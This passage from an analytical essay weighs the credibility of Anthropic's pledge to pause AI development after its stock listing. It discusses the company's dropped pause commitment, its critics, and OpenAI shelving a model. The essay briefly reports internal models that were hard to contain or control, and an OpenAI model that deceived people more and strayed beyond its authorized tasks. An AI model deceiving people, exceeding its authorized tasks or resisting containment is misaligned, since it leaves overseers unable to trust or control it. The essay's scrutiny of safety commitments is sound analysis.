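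Tallarita thinks such stakes could affect how the staff approach safety. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, also expects the money to change the culture and "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Her concern differs from his because a great success can make people surer of themselves even if they aren't greedy.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Someone with $40 million lives much like someone with $44 million. They can also afford to resign in protest, while a junior researcher with a mortgage may not be able to. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so if a founder's stake fell by $2 billion, they would personally lose $400 million and their charities would lose the rest. Their promise weakens the selfish motive to avoid a delay but may create an unselfish one, because a founder who plans to spend the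 money on malaria, for example, can sincerely regret losing it.

Employees also matter to the pledge because Tallarita's scenario depends on their support. They are the people most likely to notice a dangerous model, and their votes could help remove the trust. Whether they would defend a costly delay depends on who has stayed at the company and why.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a similar promise in September 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched safety measures to how dangerous its models were. Anthropic wrote in the policy that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became more powerful than the safeguards could handle. A critic quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses,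 whose sailors tied him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause from a new version of the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors went ahead. Time reported that the company would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

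Kaplan's argument may well be right, and Amodei relies on it too when he asks for laws that bind everyone. But Anthropic still had competitors in November, when he promised that it would take as long as necessary. If competition was reason enough to abandon a written policy, it could also lead the company to abandon a promise made in two sentences of a speech.

The prospectus, which Anthropic filed 24 days before the pledge, adds to this doubt. Mowshowitz understands it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't otherwise pace the frontier on its own. The prospectus is compatible with the pledge if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would not train or release a model it believed unsafe, but would otherwise keep up with its rivals. Many listeners probably took him to mean that Anthropic would slow down even if it fell behind, which would conflict with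 the prospectus.

### Delays and refusals that cost it something

Anthropic has also shown restraint. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became widely known, while Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch first, though nobody can know how Claude would have done.

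In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because the model was so good at finding software flaws that the company wanted defenders to use it first. The biology restrictions on Fable 5 are a different kind of restraint, because they let the company avoid a delay. Both cases suggest that Anthropic will accept less revenue for the sake of safety when it can keep some customers, but neither required it to stop training.

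Anthropic has resisted political pressure at greater cost. In the same week of February that it dropped the pause, it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating it a supply chain risk, a label meant to drive away military contractors. That week suggests the pledge is more reliable on political pressure than on business pressure, since Anthropic stood up to a government over how people could use its models but gave way to competition over how fast it would build them.

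Mowshowitz (2026) also gives a mixed verdict in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost and having a relatively strong safety culture, but thinks that culture is still inadequate for the danger.

### Critics inside and outside

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He left a company that was about to make its employees rich, which is a good reason to believe he meant it. But one resignation from a staff of thousands is little evidence of what the others think.

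On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement's central complaint was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped pause commitment. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

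The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have meant the same thing. Some presumably think Anthropic is reckless and others that it is hypocritical. The charge of hypocrisy is weaker, because Amodei has explained openly why he builds what he fears, and people can disagree with his reasons without doubting that he believes them. The dropped commitment is harder to defend, because it is on record and was exactly the kind of promise he made the next morning.

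Five days after the listing, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

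Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold models back. The reply is honest about the danger and fits a pledge that covers training as well as deployment. But "may" is weaker than "will", the word Amodei used at Nasdaq. If the report is right, Anthropic had already trained at least one model that it struggled to control. That doesn't break a promise about the future, but it shows that the company can't always tell before training whether it will be able to control a model. In such cases, Anthropic would have to become confident of its control during training, and someone would have to be willing to stop an expensive run halfway.

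### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI recently held back a finished model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

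OpenAI did this without a pledge like Amodei's. It said that the model had failed its standard, which gave outsiders something specific to ask about. Amodei's pledge would be easier to believe if Anthropic could point to a similar case and name the model, the test it failed and the release date it missed.

However, the delay lasted only weeks. OpenAI continued development throughout and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI says the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The company also has no public shareholders yet. It filed preliminary papers for a listing in June, but McQue reports that Altman has delayed the plan. OpenAI's decision therefore shows that a fiercely competitive company can refuse to release a model, but not that a listed company would.

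### The first weeks after the listing

As of 5 December, 16 days after the pledge, the strongest Claude model available to the public was Fable 5.2. Anthropic was using a different model for at least some of its research. On 2 December it published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a mathematical question open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument.

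Anthropic may be withholding that model because it isn't yet confident that the model is safe, which would mean it is keeping the part of the pledge about deployment. The model may also be unfinished, or too expensive to offer to customers. The company has not given a reason, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The part about training is even harder to check, because a pause in training wouldn't leave a visible gap in the company's products. Embedded evaluators could report a pause if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.
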